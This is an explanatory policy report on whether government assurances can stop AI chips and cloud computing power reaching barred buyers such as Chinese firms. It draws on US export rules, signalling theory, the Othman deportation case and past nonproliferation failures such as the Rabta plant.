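# Reliability of host-state assurances on export controls for AI compute and cloud access

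## What is a host-state assurance, and what is it meant to prevent?

A host-state assurance is a statement or undertaking by one government that firms under its jurisdiction will not help a buyer, or a weapons or technology programme, that another government has banned firms from supplying. Governments have exchanged such assurances over arms and nuclear goods for decades. These assurances now matter for artificial intelligence because the United States restricts who may obtain the most powerful AI chips, and many of those chips are in data centres in Southeast Asia, the Gulf and elsewhere.

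The host state is the country where the chips or data centre are located, or where the cloud firm is registered. The exporting state is the country whose law governs the goods, which in most AI cases is the United States. One business can have two host states. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a firm based in Singapore with data centres in Malaysia, which spent over $4.8 billion on Nvidia chips in two years. The company denies allegations that it diverted some of them to China. A promise from either host government might be relevant to the case, but neither has the whole business within its borders.

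### Why the United States controls chips, and where its reach ends

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, imposed the first of the current chip controls in October 2022. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS again justified the controls by saying it expected foreign military and intelligence services to use advanced AI for battlefield planning, autonomous weapons, weapons design and mass surveillance. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and a government can count and withhold chips because they are physical objects, unlike ideas or software.

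BIS sorts chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. The strictest category begins at a TPP of 4,800, or 1,600 for chips with high computing power for their size. Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip on sale since 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800.

A licence is the government's permission for a particular transaction. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, explains that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence for an export, for a transfer between parties inside a foreign country, and for a re-export, which is a shipment from the country that first received the goods to a third country. The exporter applies, and officials consider the parties and the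 chance of diversion, meaning the movement of goods to a user or use other than the declared one. For several years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) presumed that it would refuse applications to send advanced chips to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips to case-by-case review, and the US government has since allowed limited shipments of Nvidia's H200. A "barred" buyer is therefore one that may not receive particular goods without a licence, though it may be free to buy many others.

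American export law still applies to chips after they leave the United States. A foreign data-centre operator breaks it by knowingly buying chips that were exported without the necessary licence, according to a guide for operators published by Mondaq (2026). Civil penalties can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and criminal penalties can reach 20 years in prison. BIS can also put an offender on the Entity List, its list of foreign parties that cannot receive exports without a licence, which BIS usually refuses.

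American officials, however, have no power to enter a building in another country, seize a server there or question its staff. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state generally may not exercise its power on another's territory unless a rule permits it. An end-use check, in which officials visit to confirm that goods are where the buyer declared, therefore depends on the host government's consent. There are also many sites to check. In ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, a podcast discussion from January 2025, the policy analyst Jimmy Goodrich called BIS "quite limited in its enforcement capability" and compared checking every data centre, with no baseline of where the chips are, to finding a needle in a haystack. The host state has the customs officers, company registry, police and courts that the exporting state lacks there. In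 giving an assurance, the host offers to use them, or at least claims that it doesn't need to.

### Three routes to the same computing power

A Chinese firm that cannot import a restricted chip directly might still get the chip's computing power through a host state. Someone there could ship the chip on to China, the firm could buy it through a subsidiary, or the firm could rent access to it.

Onward shipment is smuggling or unlicensed re-export. A company in the host state imports the chips, apparently for its own use, and someone later sends them to China. The chips cross a border twice, so customs officers have two chances to find them.

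In a subsidiary purchase, a Chinese firm sets up or acquires a local company that buys chips and runs them in a local data centre, so the chips need never leave the host state. BIS noted in its 2025 framework that reporting had identified Chinese companies doing this in a range of countries that American controls did not then cover. Since November 2023 the licence requirement has depended on the company's headquarters as well as the destination. It applies to firms with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of arms-embargoed destinations that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The lawyer Scott Wise reported in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) that BIS issued guidance confirming this on 31 May 2026. The host state's own law may not distinguish between companies in this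 way. Its customs service is dealing with a lawful local company, and only the ownership records show the Chinese parent.

In rental, or remote access, a customer uses chips over a network without ever taking possession of them. The chips' owner may be a local cloud firm or a fully licensed American one. In the *ChinaTalk* discussion, the analyst Dylan Patel named ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. This was largely lawful, since BIS had advised that a firm providing computing capacity ships nothing to the user and so falls outside the export rules. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) contrasts that position with the control on large-scale remote access that BIS issued in November 2026.

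A minister can therefore truthfully state that no restricted chips have left the country while a Chinese subsidiary there runs thousands of them and a Chinese laboratory rents thousands more from a nearby data center. A promise to screen importers for foreign ownership would catch the subsidiary but miss the laboratory renting chips and the smuggler's front company, which may have local owners. A promise to vet cloud customers would not stop anyone from smuggling chips out of the country.

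The 2025 framework let buyers in close allied countries receive chips without a licence if they first signed a certification with separate undertakings, each closing a route to the chips or their computing capacity that the others left open. The buyer promised not to rent capacity sufficient to train the most advanced models to firms from outside the allied group, not to send the chips to any prohibited user or use, and not to transfer them to any entity whose location, headquarters or ultimate parent was outside the group.

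Malaysia's July 2025 rule covers much less. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* explains that the trade ministry now requires a permit to export, transship or transit high-performance American AI chips. It also cites a report that a Chinese company's engineers had carried 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysian data centres to develop models there and take them home. The permit requirement would not have stopped them, because the chips stayed in the data centres.

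### The forms an assurance takes

Governments give assurances in forms that differ greatly in legal weight. The table lists these forms from weakest to strongest, based on how directly a breach would have consequences for someone who could have prevented it.

| Form | Party bound | Commitment | Consequence of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister's remark | Usually nobody in law | A general intention | Embarrassment |
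| "No evidence" statement | Nobody as to the future | A report of what officials have found so far | Loss of credibility if officials knew otherwise |
| Diplomatic note | The state, politically and sometimes legally | Whatever the text specifies, such as the use of one shipment | Protest; a harder hearing for later licences |
| End-user certificate | The buyer that signs, and the host government if it countersigns | A declared user and use; no re-export without consent | Refusal of further licences, blacklisting, prosecution for a false statement |
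| Domestic law | Every person and firm in the territory | The duties in the statute | Fines or prison, if the host prosecutes |
| Treaty clause | The state, across changes of government | The agreed text | Suspension of the treaty, and any remedy it provides |
| Company agreement backed by governments | The firm that controls the chips | Detailed rules on security, customers and access | Loss of chips, licences or approved status |

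Malaysia gave several such assurances within two months. In June 2025 its trade ministry said it was examining media reports that a Chinese company was training models on servers in the country, which committed it to an inquiry but not to any particular result. In July the ministry said that Malaysia "will not tolerate the misuse of its jurisdiction for illicit trading activities", according to Ying Xian Wong's *Wall Street Journal* article *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. Nobody could take the ministry to court over that statement, but the permit requirement it announced the same day is based on the Strategic Trade Act 2010, and a shipper who ignores it faces legal action.

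A "no evidence" statement is slightly stronger than a general remark because it makes a factual claim that somebody might later disprove. Its value depends on how hard officials looked, and a government that never inspects its data centres can truthfully issue one every year. Spoken statements occasionally bind a state, but few remarks about chips are as specific as those France made about nuclear testing. In the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974, the International Court of Justice held France to public statements by its president and ministers that it would stop testing in the atmosphere, because the court found that France had intended a legal commitment.

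A diplomatic note is a formal written message from one government to another. It is more useful than a press statement because the receiving government can cite it later and ask what happened. An exchange of notes can even amount to a treaty if both sides intend it to. An end-user certificate covers a particular transaction. The buyer declares who will use the goods and for what, and promises not to pass them on without consent. If only the buyer signs, without a ministry's countersignature, the host state has promised nothing. Only the buyer signed the certification in the 2025 framework.

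Domestic law binds everyone in the host state's territory, including firms that never signed an agreement. But the host government can amend the law or leave it unenforced without breaking a promise to the exporting state. A treaty clause makes the commitment binding between the two states. American nuclear cooperation agreements are the established model. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, the partner must generally guarantee that it will not pass on American nuclear material without consent, and the United States keeps a right to demand the material back if the partner tests a nuclear explosive.

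Ranking a company agreement above a treaty is debatable. The case for it is that the firm running the servers can actually keep the promise, and has the most to lose immediately if its supply of chips stops. The best-known example is the 2024 agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati technology company G42, which the American and Emirati governments both backed. The weakness is that such an agreement does not bind other firms in the country, and even within one data centre it may bind the wrong company. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has pointed out that separate companies may own a data centre, guard it, own the chips and use the computing power. Its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) warned applicants for approved status that they might have to obtain written assurances from the other companies involved.

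A legally binding assurance can still be narrow. Malaysia's permit rule is binding law, but it covers only one of the three routes. A loosely worded ministerial pledge to keep Chinese firms away from American computing power would cover all three, but it would not be legally binding.

### An attempt to put a price on assurances

The most systematic American effort to make government promises part of chip export controls was that same 2025 framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The Biden administration published it on 15 January 2025, in its last week. It divided the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could obtain chips with few limits. Macau and Country Group D:5 remained under the existing strict controls. Every other country received a total quota of 790,000,000 TPP for 2025 to 2027. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the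 Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) put this at about 50,000 advanced graphics processing units, the type of chip that most AI runs on. Once licences had used up the quota, BIS would refuse further applications.

A government could up to double its quota, to a maximum of 1.58 billion TPP (roughly 100,000 chips), by assuring the United States of "a commitment to protect advanced computing ICs" (integrated circuits, or chips) consistent with American security interests. BIS would then add the country to a published list. The White House described these arrangements as aligning a country's export controls, clean energy and technology security with American efforts. The provision that created the increase did not specify wording for the assurance, a right of inspection or a penalty for breaking it.

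Companies could get approval for far more chips than governments could secure through assurances. A firm from the middle group could apply for its own approved status, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as requiring verifiable physical and cyber security commitments and assurances against human rights abuses. An approved company could install up to 5,064,000,000 TPP in one country by 2027, or about 320,000 chips, without counting against the national quota. A government's assurances could secure at most 50,000 extra chips, less than a sixth as many. Commercial motives may explain part of the difference, but its size suggests that BIS did not consider a promise between governments enough for the largest clusters.

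The scheme was never tested. Most exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department, now under the Trump administration, announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule. The text stayed in the federal regulations for another 18 months, until BIS formally rescinded it in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes a passage from the new rule stating that the earlier one "has never been enforced".

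The US government continued to consider trading chips for assurances for a while after the quotas ended. In March 2026 Alper and Nellis of Reuters described a draft American rule under which foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed government-to-government assurances, and installations of up to 200,000 might have required visits by American officials. According to the draft, the administration already demanded such assurances from Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

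The November 2026 rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and its suppliers file monthly reports. When reviewing applications, officials will consider how effective the country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The Commerce Department also said it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it might respond with import restrictions.

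## When does a government's promise count as evidence?

American officials who consider a host country's export controls before granting a licence must decide how much weight to give its government's assurance. A promise is evidence of compliance only to the extent that a state that will comply is more likely to make it than one that won't. If both would sign, even a solemnly worded promise is almost no evidence of compliance.

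"Comply" here means that the barred buyer does not get the chips or computing power through that country. A government that signs sincerely but fails to stop smugglers has not complied, so an official who is sure of a minister's good faith must still judge whether the government can stop the smuggling.

### Working the test with numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, turns the test into arithmetic:

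odds of compliance after the promise = odds before × (share of compliers who would make it ÷ share of non-compliers who would make it)

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose an official thinks there is a 70% chance (odds of 7 to 3) that a host state will comply. The state then pledges to prevent diversion. If 95% of compliers and 90% of non-compliers would make that pledge, the official should multiply the odds by only 1.06, which raises the chance of compliance to about 71%.

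Now suppose the pledge comes with unannounced inspections by American officials. Some honest governments would refuse on grounds of sovereignty, so perhaps 80% of compliers accept. Non-compliers have more to hide, so perhaps only 15% accept. The multiplier is now 80/15, or about 5.3, and the chance of compliance rises to about 93%.

| Invented example | Compliers who accept | Non-compliers who accept | Chance of compliance if the state accepts | Chance if it refuses |
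|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain pledge | 95% | 90% | 71% | 54% |
| Pledge with unannounced inspections | 80% | 15% | 93% | 35% |

A refusal is also informative. In the second example, it halves the official's confidence, even though a fifth of compliers would also refuse. An exporting state that asks only for plain pledges therefore loses the chance to learn from a host state's refusal of a more demanding commitment.

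Accepting inspections is weaker evidence of compliance when the reward for signing is large. If a state can get 100,000 chips by accepting, more non-compliers will take the risk, perhaps hoping to control what the inspectors see. If 60% of them accept instead of 15%, the chance that an accepting state will comply falls to about 76%. The inspections might still catch or deter diversion once they begin.

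The same reasoning applies to statements that officials have found no evidence of diversion, such as Malaysia's. Suppose diversion occurred in 300 of 1,000 similar cases. A search that catches diversion 5% of the time would find 15 of these and miss 285. Officials could then truthfully report finding nothing in 985 cases, of which 285, or about 29%, involve diversion. That is barely below the initial 30%, so the statement provides almost no evidence. If the search catches diversion 70% of the time, it misses only 90 cases, and a report of finding nothing lowers the chance of diversion to about 11%.

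That assumes officials announce whatever they find. If they would disclose only half of the cases that the better search finds, the chance of diversion after a "no evidence" statement doubles to about 22%. The listener therefore needs to know where officials looked, what they could have seen there and what they would have done about it. For example, a search of outgoing cargo that finds nothing should not change the official's estimate for rented computing power.

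### Cheap talk and costly signals

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it requires no sacrifice to send, binds nobody and cannot be checked. Cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides want similar things. *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, explains that when their interests are identical, the sender can reveal everything and the receiver can believe it, but when their interests are directly opposed, the receiver does no better than if the sender had babbled at random.

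Most host states share some of the exporting state's interests but not all of them. They want the chips to keep coming, and many would rather not become known as a smuggling route, but they would like the exporting state to respond more mildly than it would if it knew everything. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that in this kind of partial conflict, the sender divides the possible facts into ranges and in effect reveals only which range the truth lies in.

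"Strategic Information Transmission" (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) contains a standard example that can be adapted to chips. In the adapted version, the amount of diversion ranges from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The exporting state wants the severity of its controls to match the true level, and the host wants them lower by 0.1. Each side's loss is the square of the gap between the actual controls and the ones it wants. The exporting state cannot believe a precise report, because the host would always understate the diversion. The host can credibly send at most two distinct messages, "not much" for any level below 0.7 and "a lot" for any level above it. If the host wants controls lower by 0.25 or more, no message conveys anything. A vague official statement may therefore contain as much information as the exporting state could believe.

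Governments usually suffer some consequence for lying. The economist Navin Kartik, in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, places cheap talk at one end of a continuum and disclosures that the receiver can verify, where the sender may stay silent but cannot lie, at the other. A minister's remark is close to cheap talk. Handing over customs records with serial numbers is closer to verifiable disclosure, because a ministry would have to forge documents to mislead and other people could expose the forgery.

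A costly signal is an action that would be less worthwhile for a state that did not mean what it was signalling. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by ensuring that they will suffer later if they don't follow through, usually because their own public will punish them. Or they can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind.

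A host state could tie its hands by agreeing that its firms will lose their chip supply if an inspector is turned away. It could sink costs by hiring export-control investigators before it receives any chips. But Fearon's mechanism for tying hands depends on an audience that punishes broken promises, and voters in a host state may well not punish a government for failing to enforce American export controls. Some might object more to enforcement than to the broken promise. The penalty would then have to come from the exporting state or from investors. Spending may also be weak evidence, because a government that expects to profit from diversion might pay for a small inspectorate to get the chips.

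Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* adds two mechanisms to Fearon's list: instalment costs, which a state goes on paying over time, and reducible costs, which it pays at the start but can later bring down. Resident inspectors whom the host pays each year would be an instalment cost, and a deposit that the host recovers after clean audits would be a reducible cost. In Quek's experiments, all four mechanisms improved credibility when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. The experimental setting is very different from a trade ministry, but the result gives some reason to try refundable deposits.

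### Do states break promises because they cannot keep them?

A government that breaks its promise may have planned to cheat, or it may lack the means to do what it promised. Scholars of international agreements disagree about which is more common, and the answer affects what an exporting state should ask for.

Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states rarely set out to violate a treaty. They thought violations more often occur because the text is ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to carry it out, or the changes it requires take time. They acknowledged that nobody can measure how often states keep their agreements in general, so their belief that states tend to comply is a working assumption.

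Chayes and Chayes's point about capacity applies closely to chip controls. A government can keep a promise not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere simply by restraining itself, but to cut sulphur emissions it must control power stations and drivers, which takes legislation, detailed regulations, trained staff and money. A host-state assurance on chips is like the promise on emissions, because importers, data-centre operators and their customers would be the ones to breach it. Even rich countries fail at such tasks. They noted that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where the will and ability to control exports were presumably highest.

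Assurances can also easily be ambiguous. A host might take "diversion" to mean only chips that leave the country. Chayes and Chayes describe a similar problem with American compliance in the 1980s, when the Defense Department set up a legal unit to check whether tests of space-based missile defences complied with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The unit applied its rules conscientiously, but the rules were classified, no Soviet lawyer had approved them, and the United States would probably not have accepted Soviet tests on the same basis. More detailed drafting only partly solves this problem, because a list of forbidden acts suggests that anything not listed is allowed.

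If these are the main causes of breach, the remedies are clearer rules, technical help and patience. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance with treaties is generally good and that enforcement is rare, but disputed that these facts support that conclusion. In their analogy, a school orchestra that rehearses less may still make few mistakes because it chooses easier music. States may likewise comply with most treaties because most treaties ask for little more than they would have done anyway.

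In a model of two countries that would each impose 100% tariffs without an agreement, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating as the agreed tariff cuts get deeper. A 5% cut holds if each side punishes cheating by suspending cooperation for two periods. If the punishment is permanent suspension, the harshest possible, the deepest cut that holds is about 37%. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, but it is true more generally that a state must stand to lose more from breaking an agreement when it could gain more by doing so.

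Oil tankers offer a useful comparison with chips. From 1954 to 1978, an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but actual discharges were three to over thirty times the limit. In 1978, governments began requiring separate ballast tanks, which reduced the need to discharge oil. The tanks were expensive and took up cargo space, yet tanker owners complied almost perfectly. Inspectors could see whether a ship had the tanks, and ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. The new rule was easier to check than the old one, and the penalty fell on the private firm that would otherwise have profited from ignoring it.

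The two sides also differ over how much the ability to detect a breach helps. Chayes and Chayes, in work that Downs and colleagues quote, held that a high probability of discovery deters violators even without the prospect of sanctions, because discovery reduces the benefit of cheating. Decades earlier, Ikle (1960) had argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* that the risk of detection will not deter a state unless it fears that the consequences will outweigh its gains. The consequences he considered were world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, measures to restore the position that would have existed without the agreement, and measures that go beyond restoration. Restoration is only partly possible with chips, because an exporting state might recover smuggled servers but cannot undo training that has already finished.

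For AI chips, Downs and colleagues' argument seems stronger where barred buyers pay a large premium, because a breach is then profitable. The smuggler or data-centre owner profits most directly, so penalties on the host government will work only if they lead it to act against those firms. Chayes and Chayes's diagnosis fits better where a government has never had a law on rented computing power or staff who could investigate it. An exporting state can find out which problem it faces by offering help first. If a host receives clear rules, training and money, and the same firms keep diverting chips without being prosecuted, lack of capacity becomes a poor explanation.

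### Five questions to ask of an assurance

A single probability of compliance hides several different ways for a promise to fail. It is more useful to ask five questions:

1. **Is the state willing?** Its government has to prefer keeping the promise to whatever it could gain by letting it lapse, such as data-centre investment or good relations with China. Costly signals bear mainly on this question.
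2. **Does its law reach the conduct?** A statute on goods that cross the border may give officials no power over a foreign-owned subsidiary or a cloud contract. A willing minister would then have nothing to enforce.
3. **Can it see the conduct?** Customs officers can open a crate. It is much harder to find out who ultimately owns a company, and harder still to learn what a remote customer is doing on a rented server.
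4. **Will the promise last?** Chips stay useful for years, during which a government may fall, a ministry may change its rules, or the exporting state may drop the policy that gave the host a reason to cooperate.
5. **Does the recipient want the truth?** An exporting government may prefer not to know about a breach that would embarrass an ally, halt profitable sales or discredit its own decision to grant a licence.

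A host must pass on all of the first four questions to keep its promise. If it has a 90% chance of passing on each of willingness, law, sight and duration, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 66% chance of passing on all four. Strength on one question doesn't make up for weakness on another. For example, a very willing government with no power over cloud contracts still cannot prevent a barred laboratory from using them.

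The recipient's attitude works differently, because it affects whether anyone discovers a failure and acts on it. According to the historian Robert Kaufman, whom Downs and colleagues cite, the United States missed most of Japan's violations of the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, and domestic politics hindered an effective response to those that American officials knew of or suspected. When a recipient behaves like that, its failure to complain is poor evidence that the other side has complied, and the other side has less reason to comply.

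### How a human rights court weighs assurances

Judges have had to decide how far to trust foreign governments' promises in deportation cases, where a mistake could lead to torture. The European Court of Human Rights set out its method for assessing such promises in *Othman (Abu Qatada) v. the United Kingdom* in January 2012. Britain wanted to deport the preacher Abu Qatada to Jordan, which had promised in a memorandum of understanding with Britain that he would not be ill-treated.

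The court started from the premise that an assurance is never sufficient in itself. It asks whether the assurance would give enough protection in practice, and it rarely finds conditions in a country so bad that no assurance could be given any weight. In other cases, it looks at the quality of the assurance and whether the state's practices make it reliable. It listed eleven factors, most of which apply to chips in some form.

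| Factor in *Othman* | Does it carry over to chips? |
|---|---|
| Has the court seen the terms? | Yes. Outsiders cannot assess a confidential undertaking. |
| Are the terms specific or vague? | Yes. Useful terms identify the chips, customers and services covered. |
| Who gave the assurance, and can that person bind the state? | Yes. A trade minister may have no authority over data centres. |
| Will local authorities abide by the central government's promise? | Yes, and the same doubt extends to private firms. |
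| Is the conduct legal or illegal in the receiving state? | Yes, but often with the opposite effect. |
| Is the state a party to the European Convention on Human Rights? | No. Export-control groups have no comparable court. |
| How long and strong are relations between the states, and has the receiving state kept similar promises? | The record does. Close relations may also discourage awkward questions. |
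| Can monitors verify compliance objectively, including through access to the person's lawyers? | The monitoring does. The lawyers have no real equivalent. |
| Does the state have an effective system against torture, cooperate with monitors, and investigate and punish abuse? | Yes, if one substitutes export licensing, inspections and prosecutions. |
| Has the state ill-treated this person before? | Partly. A firm's record matters, but its owners can start another firm. |
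| Have courts in the sending state examined the assurance? | Rarely. US law largely shields export-licensing decisions from judicial review. |

The factor on legality needs the most care. The court is more sceptical of a promise to refrain from something illegal, such as torture, than of a promise to refrain from something lawful, such as imposing the death penalty. The judgment quotes the Canadian Supreme Court's explanation in *Suresh* (2002) that executions go through an open legal process that a government controls, whereas torture happens despite the law, sometimes because the state cannot control its own officials. With chips, private firms carry out most of the conduct in question. If renting computing power to a Chinese laboratory is lawful in the host state, its government may have no means of stopping a firm from doing so, and its promise is therefore worth less. An enforced ban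 would make the promise more reliable.

In *Othman*, the court concluded that Jordan's promise removed the real risk of ill-treatment, even though it found that torture in Jordan was systematic, that the country's intelligence service practised it with impunity, and that the memorandum might not be binding in Jordanian law. The court accepted the promise because the text was detailed, the king had approved it, senior intelligence officials had helped to negotiate it, and a breach would have damaged relations with Britain. An independent centre would also visit the prisoner. The centre had no direct experience of monitoring, but the court agreed with a British tribunal that what mattered was the fact of the visits.

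Legal form therefore mattered less than whether the people who would have to keep the promise helped negotiate it. For assurances about chips, this is a reason to ask whether the customs service, the data-centre regulator and the main operators took part, or only the foreign ministry.

Timing mattered as well. The judgment contrasts Jordan's arrangements with those in an earlier case, in which Swedish diplomats first visited a man five weeks after Sweden sent him to Egypt, when the period of greatest danger had passed. An inspector who reaches a data centre months after a suspicious shipment may also be too late.

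The comparison has limits. Abu Qatada was one famous man in state custody who could complain to a visitor, whereas private companies hold chips by the thousand, and there may be nobody on site with a reason to report misuse. The legal standard also differs, because the ban on torture is absolute. The court cannot balance a real risk of torture against the benefits of deportation, but an exporting government may accept some leakage in exchange for sales and influence.

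None of the eleven factors directly addresses whether the sending government wants to know the truth, although scrutiny by its courts might help to correct for any reluctance. Human rights groups that intervened in the case argued that neither government would want to admit a breach, and that the sending state would also worry about jeopardising future deportations. A government that has approved large chip exports on the basis of an assurance is in much the same position.

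Despite the assurance on torture, the European Court of Human Rights (2012) blocked Abu Qatada's deportation because of the risk that his trial in Jordan would use evidence obtained by torture, which the memorandum had not dealt with adequately. The ruling led Britain and Jordan to negotiate a treaty that addressed such evidence, and Britain deported him in 2013.

### Why a weak promise can still be worth having

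A promise can also change what a state does later, apart from what it reveals about the state's intentions. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, credits Fearon with separating these two functions, commitment and signalling, which scholars had often confused. As a signal, the plain pledge in the invented example raised the estimated chance of compliance by only one percentage point. It might still give an honest official in the host's customs service grounds to demand staff, or to overrule a colleague who wants to let a shipment through unchecked. Chayes and Chayes similarly argue that anyone in a bureaucracy who proposes openly breaking an agreed rule bears a heavy burden of persuasion.

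A promise also gives other states grounds to blame a government that breaks it. The ABM Treaty required each side to put its early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outwards. The Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. It maintained for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space, but eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate it. Without the treaty the radar would have been lawful, and the United States would have had much less to complain about. Promises that are not legally binding can have the same effect. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, in which the Soviet bloc accepted human rights provisions, was explicitly non-binding, yet Chayes and Chayes credit instruments of this kind with helping to set off the revolutions of the 1980s in Eastern Europe and Latin America.

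A promise's value as evidence depends on its wording. If a trade ministry promises in writing to report every change of ownership at a large data centre within 30 days, American officials can ask for the reports a year later and draw conclusions if there are none. They can't do this if the ministry has said only that it opposes misuse.

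## Did earlier pledges keep firms out of nuclear, chemical and missile programmes?

Governments' earlier assurances about their own firms had mixed results. There are enough documents on four countries to compare what officials promised with what they knew and what the firms did. West German companies helped to build a poison-gas plant in Libya, Chinese companies sold nuclear and missile goods to Pakistan and Iran, Russian institutes helped Iran's missile engineers, and a Malaysian factory made centrifuge parts for Libya. China largely kept a 1997 promise to start no new nuclear projects in Iran, but American prosecutors allege that a Chinese company was still trying to supply Iran with missile material in 2022, despite a broader promise in 2000.

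These cases are a selected sample, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from them. A broken promise may lead to press leaks, a parliamentary inquiry and a trial, which all leave records, while a sale that a government quietly stops may leave none. Around 1990, for example, the Dutch government blocked a company in the Netherlands from building a pesticide plant in Iran that would have handled an ingredient of the nerve agent VX. It acted after American lobbying and on a guarantee of confidentiality, and the case is known only because reporters found out.

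If broken promises are more likely to come to light than kept ones, the known cases can overstate how often promises fail. Suppose, hypothetically, that governments make 1,000 promises and keep 900, and that researchers eventually learn of 5% of the kept promises and half of the broken ones. They would know of 45 successes and 50 failures, so promises would appear to fail more than half the time when the true rate was 10%. Undiscovered breaches have the opposite effect, making promises look more reliable than they were. The cases can still show how promises fail and what helped others hold.

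### West Germany and the plant at Rabta

In 1984 Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, head of the West German firm Imhausen-Chemie, accepted a $150 million contract, supposedly for a plant to make medicines and insecticides. According to Time, he admitted at his trial that he had realised soon afterwards that it was for nerve gas. He carried on, using a dummy company in Hong Kong, and made a $12 million profit. Libya maintained that the plant, at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli, was for pharmaceuticals.

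The United States first raised the matter privately in May 1988, when its embassy in Bonn gave the West German foreign ministry an informal note naming Imhausen. On 15 November the secretary of state, George Shultz, and the CIA director, William Webster, briefed Chancellor Helmut Kohl and his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, in Washington. Kohl promised a prompt investigation and, if necessary, tighter laws. These dates come from a chronology that the West German government gave parliament in February 1989 (Bundesregierung 1989). According to *After the Imhausen/Rabta Case* (Badelt 1990), the Americans found the response inadequate and leaked the story to the press around New Year.

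Kohl's government then defended the company. On 5 January 1989 Kohl complained to President Reagan of an "escalating campaign" and a lack of legal evidence, though he repeated that he would change the law if necessary. By 7 January officials had cleared Imhausen and said they had no proof that Rabta was a chemical weapons plant, the American military newspaper Stars and Stripes (1989) reported. Genscher gave the clearest undertaking when he met Shultz in Paris that day, saying the government would do everything in its power to prevent German citizens and companies from helping to produce chemical weapons abroad, according to the next day's Stars and Stripes. On 11 January Kohl called such help "totally unacceptable" but told reporters that the United States must produce solid evidence, Stars and Stripes also reported.

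The denials collapsed within days. On 12 January Kohl's spokesman admitted that the government had "indications of the possible participation of German companies or persons" (Los Angeles Times, 1989). Four days later the finance minister, Gerhard Stoltenberg, said the government had to assume that part of the factory could produce poison gas (Los Angeles Times, *Bonn Confirms Libya Poison Gas Plant*).

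Officials had known much of this for months. In August 1987 the BND, the West German foreign intelligence service, had concluded from satellite images that Rabta was very probably a chemical weapons plant. On 20 October 1988, eleven weeks before he complained to Reagan, Kohl received a summary that mentioned Imhausen's possible involvement. In November the BND told his office that Imhausen had supplied components and chemicals through Hong Kong, and that state-owned Salzgitter had supplied a plan of the plant. On 4 January 1989, the same week officials cleared Imhausen, the BND reported that the plant's construction and safety features pointed to chemical weapons.

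The government had reasons for caution. Its early information was contradictory. On 26 January 1988 the embassy in Tripoli reported a claim that German firms were involved. In an assessment dated the next day, the BND replied to an earlier embassy report that, as far as it knew, no West German firm had taken part. American experts who came to Bonn that December were convinced that Imhausen had planned the plant, but they had no specific evidence to offer. The BND did not want its information used in court because that could expose its sources, and Stoltenberg said the agency had urged the government not to investigate the firm openly. These were good reasons to say little in public, but not to publicly clear the firm.

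The clearance came from a customs audit. In its first stage, from 2 to 5 January, the auditors looked for illegal exports and found none. In the second stage they established that Imhausen had sold plans and know-how for a chemical plant to the Hong Kong company for DM 32.4 million, but exporting such know-how required no licence. West German law also did not forbid a German engineer to work on a chemical weapons plant abroad. Auditors who looked only for offences could therefore truthfully report finding none, even if a firm had given Libya a great deal of help.

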